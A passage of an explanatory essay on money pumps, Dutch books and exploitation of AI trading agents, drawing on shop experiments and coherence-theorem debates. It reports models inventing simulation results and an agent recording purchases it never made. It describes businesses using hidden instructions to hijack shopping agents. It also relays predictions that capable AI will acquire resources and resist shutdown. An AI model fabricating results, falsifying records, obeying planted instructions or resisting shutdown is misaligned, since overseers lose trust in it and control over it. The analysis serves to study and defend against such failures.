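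Other kinds of training can help too. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues reduced inconsistencies by rewarding a model for accurate forecasts, without targeting consistency itself. Kim and colleagues trained models to reduce predictable shifts in their beliefs, which make diachronic Dutch books possible.

One can also correct the answers afterwards, as Chadwick and colleagues did. For example, replacing probabilities of 60% for both rain and no rain with 50% each lowers the sum of the squared errors from 0.52 to 0.50, whether or not it rains. Dragonevskiy shows that moving to the nearest coherent probabilities always reduces this error, but it doesn't always put more answers on the right side of 50%. In Dragonevskiy's test, the correction raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2% for claims and their negations but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% for differently worded versions of the same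 claim. The method also requires someone to collect the related answers first.

Reasoning can reduce incoherence without further training. Filbry and colleagues invented a world of fictional proteins, told models all the relevant probabilities, and compared their updated beliefs with exact conditionalization. By the end, models without reasoning gave the right protein a probability at least 30 percentage points below the exact value. With reasoning, their updates were almost exact. When the calculation was too hard to do directly, models sometimes made up the results of simulations they hadn't run. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it ran the simulations and came close to the correct probabilities.

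### Would a model see the trades coming?

A trader can use a model's stated probabilities against it only if the model acts on them. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical diagnoses. Models were asked for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate session, for a diagnosis. Suppose a model gives a hundred patients a 30% chance of having the condition but diagnoses it in only some of them. If those patients turn out to have it more often than the rest, the model's decisions reflect information that its stated probability left out. According to Andrews, the study found cases like this. A Dutch book built on a model's stated probabilities may therefore fail when the model chooses which bets to accept.

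None of these studies told a model about a whole series of trades in advance and then let it choose step by step, and no other published study seems to have done so. Song and colleagues presented each choice without memory of the others, so they couldn't test foresight.

A proper test would need a model whose preferences stay cyclic within one conversation. A model that looked ahead would pay in the upfront pump but not in the standard one, and a myopic model would do the reverse. Researchers would also have to disguise the offers, because the model may recognise money pumps from its training text.

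## What happens when AI agents trade repeatedly with counterparties that want their money?

Companies already let AI agents buy and sell with real money, and several agents have lost some of it. An agent can lose money in three main ways. Its preferences or odds may be inconsistent, so that trades it accepts one at a time add up to a loss. The counterparty may deceive it or know more than it does. Or it may bargain badly and accept a worse price than it could have got. Only inconsistency leads to the kind of sure loss that money pumps and Dutch books produce, and most of the reported losses seem to have other causes.

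### Shops run by AI agents

The best-documented case is a small shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company ran the shop with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office chat system. The customers were employees, many of whom enjoyed trying to get things cheaply.

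The agent's net worth fell most sharply when it bought many metal cubes and sold them at a loss. It had quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Employees also talked it into discounts and got some items for free, including a tungsten cube. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It lost money to its customers because it bargained badly and didn't look up information it could easily have found.

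One episode looks more like inconsistency. An employee asked why the shop gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. The agent announced that it would stop offering discount codes, then brought them back within days. But a customer could have turned this reversal into a money pump only if the shop had also bought its goods back at full price.

In the second phase, the shop used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, with better tools, and weeks with losses became rare. Employees could still fool it. One asked it to fix a price now for a large amount of onions in January. The shop's manager, a second AI agent, proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the market price rose. At $1 a pound, it would have owed $140. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts.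 The agents didn't know the law, but the contract was a gamble, since the shop could also have gained if prices fell. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that *Wall Street Journal* reporters testing the same system talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock.

Later agents have been harder to trick. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an Andon Labs agent that bought supplies for a *Fortune* conference. An editor forged a letter from the hotel to get an improper request through, and the agent rejected it. Andon Labs' co-founder, Lukas Petersson, said he doubted people could do much better than the vending-machine agent does now.

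Agents have done less well at running larger businesses. Andon Labs' café in Stockholm lost nearly $6,000 before fixed costs between March and early June 2026, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was running it. According to a post quoted by AI Engineer (2026), the model ordered too much and was easy to fool. In San Francisco, a Claude-based agent called Luna opened a shop in April with a budget of $100,000. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), just over $60,000 was left after about five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and running the AI had cost about the same. Agents can also lose money without being exploited. Luna charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25, which probably drove customers away.

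Fake shops can also deceive agents that shop for people. The data company Spokeo counted 65 online shops that imitated the sites of 60 major brands. Hayes reports in *AI Shopping Bots Are Falling for AI-Built Scam Stores* that the AI search service Perplexity recommended one such shop as a clothing brand's official site. An agent can lose money even without a hostile counterparty. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that an AI trading bot mistakenly sent someone $250,000 instead of a small tip.

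### Stronger and weaker bargainers

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when agents of unequal ability bargain. Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, each of whom had $100 to spend. In the market whose deals people carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran simulated markets in which it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

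On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences are large because the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice, and their fairness ratings were similar to everyone else's.

Here, people with weaker agents lost out to people with stronger ones. This was not a sure loss, because the price also depended on the buyer, so Haiku couldn't have guaranteed itself $65. If the owner would have accepted $30, both sides still gained from the sale at $38. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of simulated consumer markets, similarly warns that people with weaker agents face significant financial losses against stronger ones.

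An agent may also turn down money deliberately. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that in several studies, language models rejected low offers unless researchers told them to maximise their gains. Rejecting a low offer may leave the person an agent represents worse off, even if the agent cares about fairness and so is no worse off by its own preferences.

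Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a larger simulated market at Microsoft, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent had to find a restaurant or contractor that met all the customer's requirements at the lowest price. Some businesses used fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions to the customer's agent. Businesses that used hidden instructions often received all the payments from GPT-4o and two small open models, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every trick.

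Even without deception, the agents shopped badly. They accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. An agent that doesn't wait for other offers can't compare prices. When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, the total benefit to customers fell by 44% with GPT-5, which the researchers had set to reason very little, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

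Agents can also bid too much. In *Cattle Trade* (2026), seven language models and three simple programs that followed fixed rules played 98 games of bidding and bargaining. One model quickly ran down its cash by overbidding, while the programs kept theirs stable.

In *CoffeeBench* (2026), agents running simulated coffee businesses traded goods in a circle, as in a money pump. But they arranged these trades themselves because they were under pressure to meet targets, as companies that commit accounting fraud do, so the circle doesn't show that the agents had cyclic preferences.

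### Signs of inconsistency in markets

Some experiments have found inconsistent choices that a trader might exploit. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested four families of models in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. The models bid 2.67 below this on average, and 3.44 below it when the instructions described the same outcomes as losses from an initial sum. Bidding too low made them miss chances to buy at a profit, but the experiment didn't let a trader buy under one description and sell under another.

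Researchers have also adapted a classic experiment on share prices. At the end of every period, each share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, and the experimenters buy it back for 14 after the last period. Cash earns 5% interest per period. The average dividend is 0.7, which is 5% of 14, so a share is worth 14 throughout. Human traders often push the price far above 14.

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran such markets in *LLM Trading*, using models that are now old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o traded close to 14, while Grok-2 and GPT-3.5 produced bubbles. When six models competed with each other, their average final portfolios ranged from about 669 to 690, so no model took much money from the others.

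*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) studied 14 models and found that they tended to sell shares that had risen in value and keep those that had fallen. The price an agent paid for a share doesn't affect what the share will pay in future. If two copies of a model hold identical shares, one bought for 10 and the other for 18, it makes no sense for the first to be more willing to sell at 14. To turn this inconsistency into a money pump, though, a trader would also have to sell the share back to the agent for more than the trader paid.

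Buying in a bubble isn't usually a sure loss either, because the buyer may be able to resell at a higher price. But in the last period, anyone who pays 15 for a share will get back at most 15 (the final payment of 14 plus a dividend of 1), while the same 15 in cash would grow to 15.75. An agent can avoid this loss by doing the calculation, whatever the other traders do.

Real trading agents can lose money by predicting prices badly. In *Can Agentic Trading Systems Pay for Their Own Intelligence?*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether such agents earn enough to cover what they cost to run. They traced poor results to DeepSeek-V3.2 choosing assets badly and GLM-4.7 timing its trades badly, which agents with consistent preferences can also do.

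### When does a deployed agent choose myopically?

A model that can look ahead may still trade like a myopic agent if it receives each offer in a separate session, with no record of earlier trades. The same thing can happen when a company runs many copies of a model and a counterparty sends each offer to a different copy. The counterparty can profit even if no copy has cyclic preferences. If one copy will sell a printer for $90 and another will buy it for $100, the counterparty makes $10 each time.

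An agent that runs for months also has trouble remembering. The shop's full history was too long for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to process at once, so the agent had to keep notes. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy for its staff but later forgot it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory for existing policies (News Anyway, *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores*, 2026).

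Records can also be wrong. Lichtenberg describes how the conference agent received dozens of requests at once and recorded purchases it hadn't made. And an accurate record doesn't make preferences consistent. Ouyang and Sui gave each agent its balance, past trades and own notes in every round, yet the agents still held on to losing shares.

Deployed agents also rarely know what a counterparty will offer next. A loss in the first round of a pump may therefore show only that the agent knew less than the counterparty, and a loss of that kind fails the fair test for a money pump. By the third or fourth round, an agent with a record of its trades could see the pattern, so ignorance explains less of the loss.

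### A purchasing agent and a broker

To see how much a record is worth, consider a hypothetical agent that buys paper for an office and has a contract with supplier A. Suppliers A, B and C charge the same price but differ in other ways:

- A has the best paper, followed by B and then C.
- B delivers fastest, followed by C and then A.
- C is the most reliable, followed by A and then B.

The agent prefers whichever of any two suppliers is better in more respects. It therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It will pay up to $30 to switch to a supplier it prefers, however much it has already paid. A broker will arrange any switch for $20.

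If the agent judges each offer alone and keeps no record, the broker can move it from A to C, then to B, then back to A. The agent pays $60 per cycle and ends up with the contract it started with. With one offer a week, it would switch 52 times in a year and pay $1,040 to end up with C, which it could have had for $20.

A ledger of past contracts and fees helps only if the agent checks new offers against it. Suppose the agent won't pay to go back to a supplier it has already used. It stops after two switches, having paid $40 to end up with B, which it likes less than A.

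A better check compares each offer, including all fees so far, with everything the agent has held before. The agent can still switch to C, because it prefers C to A even after paying $20. But it must then refuse B, because it once had A for no fee and prefers A to B, so it pays $20 once and stays with C. Repeating the offer of B doesn't help the broker, because the ledger still includes A.

The broker could also ask for money first, as in the upfront pump. He offers to go away for $20, and says he will otherwise offer B and then C for free. Without a ledger, an agent that looks ahead pays, while a myopic agent gets C for free. An agent that uses the better check also gets C for free, even if it looks ahead, because paying would leave it with the same contract and $20 less.

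The table shows the fees that the agent pays in one series of three offers.

| Agent | Broker leaves after a refusal | Broker repeats refused offers | Broker asks for $20 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each offer alone, no ledger | $60 | $60 | $0 |
| Looks ahead, no ledger | $20 | $60 | $20 |
| Judges each offer alone, won't return to an earlier supplier | $40 | $40 | $0 |
| Compares each offer with everything it has held | $20 | $20 | $0 |

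If the broker keeps repeating his offers, the agents without a ledger can lose another $60 each cycle, while those with a ledger pay nothing more.

### Which safeguards would help?

Anthropic added several safeguards in the second phase of its shop, though none were designed to prevent money pumps. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also instructed it to research prices and delivery times before giving a quote, and considered this one of the most effective changes. We can't tell how much each change helped, because Anthropic also switched to newer models and the employees grew tired of asking for discounts.

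These measures make an agent less likely to sell below cost or deliver goods to someone who never pays. They wouldn't stop the broker, who charges an honest fee for a supplier the agent prefers. A ledger check like the one in the example would stop him, but Anthropic doesn't report testing one.

Suppose every copy of the purchasing agent uses a shared price list that values a contract with A at $1,010, B at $1,000 and C at $1,020. The agent would refuse to pay $20 to move from A to C, which is worth only $10 more. With a single value for each supplier, its preferences can't form a cycle, so none of the three pumps works. The list would also stop a counterparty from buying from one copy and selling to another at a higher price. But the values might be wrong, and a customer might talk an agent that can edit the list into changing them.

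Spending limits reduce the damage but don't remove the inconsistency. A $50 limit on each payment wouldn't stop the broker, who asks for only $20 at a time. A $100 annual limit on fees to any one broker would stop him after five switches, unless he came back under another name.

Even in the ruinous version of the upfront pump, where the agent would pay over a million dollars at the first offer, a $50 limit wouldn't prevent all losses. The agent would have to refuse every offer above $50, but it would accept the next one, B for exactly $50, because it prefers each offer to the one after it. Luna's $100,000 budget was a similar limit on the whole business, and the shop still lost money slowly.

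How much human approval helps depends on what the reviewer sees. The agent in Anthropic's shop had to check with a person before buying anything, while the agents in Project Deal completed their deals without asking anyone. A reviewer who saw only one of the broker's offers at a time might approve each $20 switch for the same reason the agent did. If they saw the whole ledger, they would notice that the office had paid $60 to get back to supplier A. A reviewer would probably also question the upfront payment, since the office gets only a promise in return.

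Using another AI model as the reviewer worked less well. The shopkeeper needed approval for financial decisions from its manager, which Anthropic named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots.

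According to News Anyway, Andon Labs also runs a separate system that continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff if Luna breaks a rule. The system could catch a pump if the instructions forbade paying to return to an earlier contract. Without such a rule, each trade would look normal.

### What would it cost to find a cycle?

The broker has to discover the agent's preferences before he can use them. With three suppliers, he can ask three questions, one about each pair. With ten suppliers, there are 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. If the agent chose at random between each pair, a quarter of those sets would form cycles on average, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers for each set are cycles.

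Real models seem much more consistent than that, at least when they choose between simple gambles. But even if only one set of suppliers in a hundred formed a cycle, the broker would need to ask only about 300 questions on average to find one. If each question cost one cent, he would spend $3 to find a pump that earns $60 per cycle.

The agent also has to act on its answers consistently. If it makes the expected choice 90% of the time, the broker has only a 73% chance of completing three trades in a row (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). But if the agent has no memory, he can repeat a refused offer in a new session. He would need about 1.1 attempts per trade on average, so random errors would hardly protect the agent.

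He must also be able to supply all three contracts. If the agent stops early, he may be left with a contract he can't use, though he keeps the fees he has collected. Competition could cost him more, because if other brokers offered the same switches for $1 each, a full cycle would cost the agent only $3.

Deceiving an agent is usually easier than finding a cycle in its preferences. The reporters who emptied the shop didn't need to know what the agent preferred, and a failed attempt would have wasted only a message. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) notes that people usually tried to fool or manipulate the company's agents several times a day at every site. As agents get better at spotting lies, money pumps may become more attractive, because a broker can run one without saying anything false.

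## Does being exploitable show that an agent is irrational, or that it will change?

The purchasing agent's preferences let the broker take $60 from it in three trades. This alone doesn't show that the preferences are irrational, or that the agent will change them. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether such preferences are irrational, while some writers on AI safety have predicted that capable AI systems will get rid of them.

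### From a possible loss to a verdict

Gustafsson bases his verdict on two premises. One, which he calls the *Principle of Unexploitability*, is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free. More exactly, if you know what you will be offered and would keep X by refusing every offer, it is irrational to follow a plan that leaves you with X minus a fee.

The other premise is the *Principle of Preferential Invulnerability*. If some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to break a requirement of rationality, then those preferences are irrational in every situation. Gustafsson defends this by arguing that being rational shouldn't depend on luck. If two coffee drinkers have the same cyclic preferences, they are equally irrational, even if only one ever meets a trader. So it doesn't matter how unlikely the pump is. He adds that he isn't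 trying to show that cyclic preferences tend to have bad effects.

The pump does have to be possible, and for some preferences it may not be. Gustafsson discusses a traveller who prefers staying at home to going to Rome, and going to Rome to mountaineering. If the only alternative to staying at home is mountaineering, the traveller goes mountaineering, because staying would be cowardly. These preferences don't form a cycle if we treat "staying at home when the only alternative is Rome" as a separate outcome. If the traveller also prefers mountaineering to that outcome, there is a cycle, but no trader can offer a choice between the two, because once mountaineering is on offer, Rome is no longer the only alternative. Gustafsson answers that the traveller may reasonably care about being a coward, but not about the list of alternatives as such. If we describe the outcome as "staying at home without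 being a coward", a choice between it and mountaineering is possible, and so is the pump.

The Principle of Unexploitability applies only to agents that pay. Under it, an agent that misses a free gain isn't thereby irrational, although Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, suggests that missing one might be just as bad. Gustafsson keeps the principle narrow because every agent must miss a sure gain in an endless series of improving offers, so a broader principle would imply that everyone is irrational.

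Hájek likewise requires a Dutch book argument to show that people who follow the rule can avoid the loss. Ideally, it would prove that they are always safe, but he thinks it may be enough that at least some of them are. Agents that maximise expected utility meet the stronger standard in finite series, provided their tastes stay the same and they value later choices consistently. But an agent with gaps in its preferences can also be safe if it never takes anything worse than an option it has turned down.

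### Can exploitable preferences be well grounded?

Rabinowicz accepts that a trader can exploit a far-sighted agent with cyclic preferences, but he denies that this alone makes the preferences irrational. He thinks we should judge an attitude by its grounds as well as its consequences, and that only an extreme pragmatist would ignore the grounds.

One of his examples shows what such grounds might be. People save time by walking across a beautiful lawn. One more crossing never does visible damage, so it always seems better to cross once more. But enough crossings ruin the lawn, and the time saved isn't worth that, so no crossings would be better than many. Each judgement seems reasonable, but together they form a cycle.

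Rabinowicz also compares cyclic preferences with the beliefs of someone who expects to be brainwashed. That person's distrust of their later beliefs is reasonable but exploitable. He mentions the obvious objection that this person expects their judgement to get worse, while an agent with cyclic preferences expects its preferences to stay the same. The comparison therefore shows that exploitable attitudes can be rational, but not that cyclic preferences are.

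The brainwashing case also limits how far we can extend Gustafsson's premises, which concern preferences that stay fixed throughout the offers. A similar premise about changing beliefs would imply that the person who expects the brainwashing is irrational, and that seems wrong.

A competent agent is exploitable only if it decides on each offer separately, so Rabinowicz concludes in his 2014 paper that the arguments give conditional advice, which is to avoid these preferences if you will make your decisions one at a time. The advice is still useful, because people often can't settle distant decisions in advance. It is less useful when all the bets arrive together, because the agent then loses money only if it ignores the other bets while considering each one, and Rabinowicz doubts that anyone decides like this. He therefore finds money pumps more compelling than the classic Dutch books.

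Isaac Levi objected that if an agent could decide on the whole series of trades but doesn't consider doing so, it is irrational just for that. The loss would then come from how the agent deliberates, not from its preferences. Rabinowicz replies that nobody considers every available option, since there are always more detailed plans. He agrees with Levi that some sacrifices are too great to make just to avoid the loss. Levi said that an agent that gives up a preference because it loses it money is like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes are sour.

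### Was the inconsistency there all along?

Some philosophers reply that the bets only illustrate an inconsistency the agent already had, which would explain why it doesn't matter whether a bookmaker exists. Hájek points out that anyone who goes to Venice might die there, but that this is hardly a reason to stay away. He also mentions David Christensen's example of a Bayesian Thought Police who torture people for breaking the rules of probability. Breaking the rules would then be unwise, but the torture wouldn't show that anything was wrong with the beliefs.

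Brian Skyrms once argued that a person open to a Dutch book values the same thing in two ways. The agent with the two rain tickets, for example, values them separately at a total of $1.20 but knows that the pair pays exactly $1. Rabinowicz answers that this is a contradiction only if a package must be worth the sum of its parts, and often it isn't. A knife may be more useful than a fork, but a knife and a fork are more useful than two knives.

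The cutlery example doesn't justify how the agent values the two tickets. A knife and fork are worth more together because people use them together, but a ticket on rain doesn't make a ticket on dry weather any more or less useful. We would need some other reason why the pair should be worth 20 cents less than its parts. Rabinowicz is right, though, that the difference isn't a mistake in logic.

The same reply is less helpful for money pumps, because anyone can spot cyclic preferences without watching the agent trade. If a cycle is already an inconsistency, the pump only illustrates it. Levi held roughly this view: he rejected cycles because the agent can't choose rationally among all three options, and he found Rabinowicz's pump far less convincing. But if an agent can choose sensibly from the whole set, as Rabinowicz thinks some can, the pump doesn't reveal a further contradiction. A critic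 of cyclic preferences then has to argue, as Gustafsson does, that knowingly paying for nothing is itself irrational.

### Will capable AI systems come to maximise expected utility?

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2007 and 2008 that a system that doesn't maximise expected utility has weaknesses that make it lose resources for no benefit. He expected self-improving systems to remove these weaknesses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, later developed the argument. He cites a family of mathematical results, often called *coherence theorems*, to argue that we can describe an agent as maximising expected utility if it never defeats its own purposes, for example by paying a cent to flip a switch and another cent to flip it back. People who accept this often infer that advanced AI systems will tend to acquire resources and resist being switched off.

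In a paper summarised by Harris, the philosopher Adam Bales divides the prediction into three claims: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what an agent that maximises expected utility will do. Bales argues that all three are false.

In 2023, Elliott Thornley challenged the link between exploitation and expected utility. He argued that there are no coherence theorems, meaning theorems which show that every agent is liable to choose a dominated strategy unless it can be described as maximising expected utility. The table shows what some of the cited results establish.

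| Theorem | What it assumes | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Preferences that are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and continuity | We can describe the agent as maximising expected utility |
| Savage | A similar list of axioms, without given probabilities | The same, with probabilities derived from the preferences |
| Complete class theorem | Complete and transitive preferences | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some suitable probabilities |
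| Dutch book theorem | Betting prices that match the agent's beliefs | Beliefs that break the rules of probability allow a sure loss |

The first two results don't involve losses. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes that the agent can rank its options. The Dutch book theorem restricts only the agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

Money pumps connect preferences with losses only if we make assumptions about how the agent chooses. Thornley rejects the assumption that an agent with gaps in its preferences won't follow the rule that protects it. He also points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms rely on completeness. The full versions do, but as Gustafsson sets them out, the upfront pump against cycles doesn't need completeness, and neither does the pump in which an agent pays to avoid a later offer of $1 million. Thornley's objection therefore helps agents that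 can't compare some options, but not the coffee drinker.

One critic replied that every theorem has assumptions and that a plain-language summary has to leave some out. The critic also proved a small coherence theorem. It assumes that an agent has a price for switching between any two situations and never loses money overall on a series of switches that returns it to where it started. If such an agent would pay $1 to move from one situation to a second and $1 to move from there to a third, it must demand at least $2 to return to the first. Its preferences therefore can't form a cycle.

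Thornley accepted the proof but answered that it rules out only cycles and doesn't show that the agent maximises expected utility. Giving the agent a price for every switch also assumes completeness. He and the critic eventually agreed on most of the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. The critic thought it mattered more that none of these results shows that an AI system will have goals at all. Others have defended completeness directly, as Gustafsson does with his Precaution Money Pump.

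Even if AI systems do come to maximise expected utility, we can predict little about their behaviour from that alone. A commuter who pays for a train to work and another home ends the day back where they started, but they haven't been exploited, because they wanted to be at work in between. Similarly, an agent that enjoyed trading for its own sake could keep paying to go from A to C to B and back to A forever, and still maximise expected utility. We have to know what an agent cares about to predict that it will protect its money.

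### From a possible pump to a repaired agent

Gustafsson's verdict requires only that a money pump be possible, but the prediction about AI also requires that someone offer the pump, that the agent or its developers notice the loss, and that they respond by making the agent coherent.

Some cycles are too weak to exploit even in principle. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, a short forum post, describes an agent that would trade around its cycle for free but wouldn't pay any fee. Gustafsson would instead have it accept a small chance of losing one unit. The post objects that this chance might have to be smaller than is physically possible. A reader replied that a lottery ticket would work in practice. But if each trade gave the agent a one-in-a-billion chance of owing $1, a trader making a thousand trades a second would need more than eleven days to earn $1 on average. The post concludes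 that an agent can violate the axioms only when it doesn't matter. That is too general, because the purchasing agent would pay up to $30 for each switch.

An agent can also lose money this way without meeting a hostile trader. Hájek notes that even a bumbling or kindly bookmaker could sell someone a Dutch book by accident. If every supplier charged new customers a joining fee, the purchasing agent could pay a fee at each step of its cycle, even without a broker. This supports the prediction that exploitable agents will change, since incoherent agents would then lose money in ordinary business. But coherent preferences would have prevented few of AI agents' known losses.

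Noticing the loss may not be enough to make an agent change either. An agent that looks ahead foresees the upfront pump and pays anyway, because it likes the alternative less. It would accept a change to its preferences if that cost less than the fees it expected to save. If it pays a broker $20 twice a year and retraining it would cost $1,000, retraining would take 25 years to pay for itself.

A narrower fix often takes less work than making an agent's preferences coherent. The ledger check stopped the broker in all three versions of the pump without changing the agent's cyclic preferences. The prediction that exploitable agents will become coherent is more plausible for an agent with many kinds of task, because writing a separate safeguard for each could take more work than giving the agent one consistent ranking. Even then, developers may want to leave gaps in a system's preferences so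 that it will accept being shut down, and they can add the rule that protects those gaps.

If the developers do want a consistent ranking, they still have to decide which of the purchasing agent's three preferences to reverse.

| Preference they reverse | New ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C |
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |

Each of the three rankings makes the agent choose a different supplier. Since all three stop the pump, the developers have to choose between them by asking whether the office cares most about paper quality, fast delivery or reliability.
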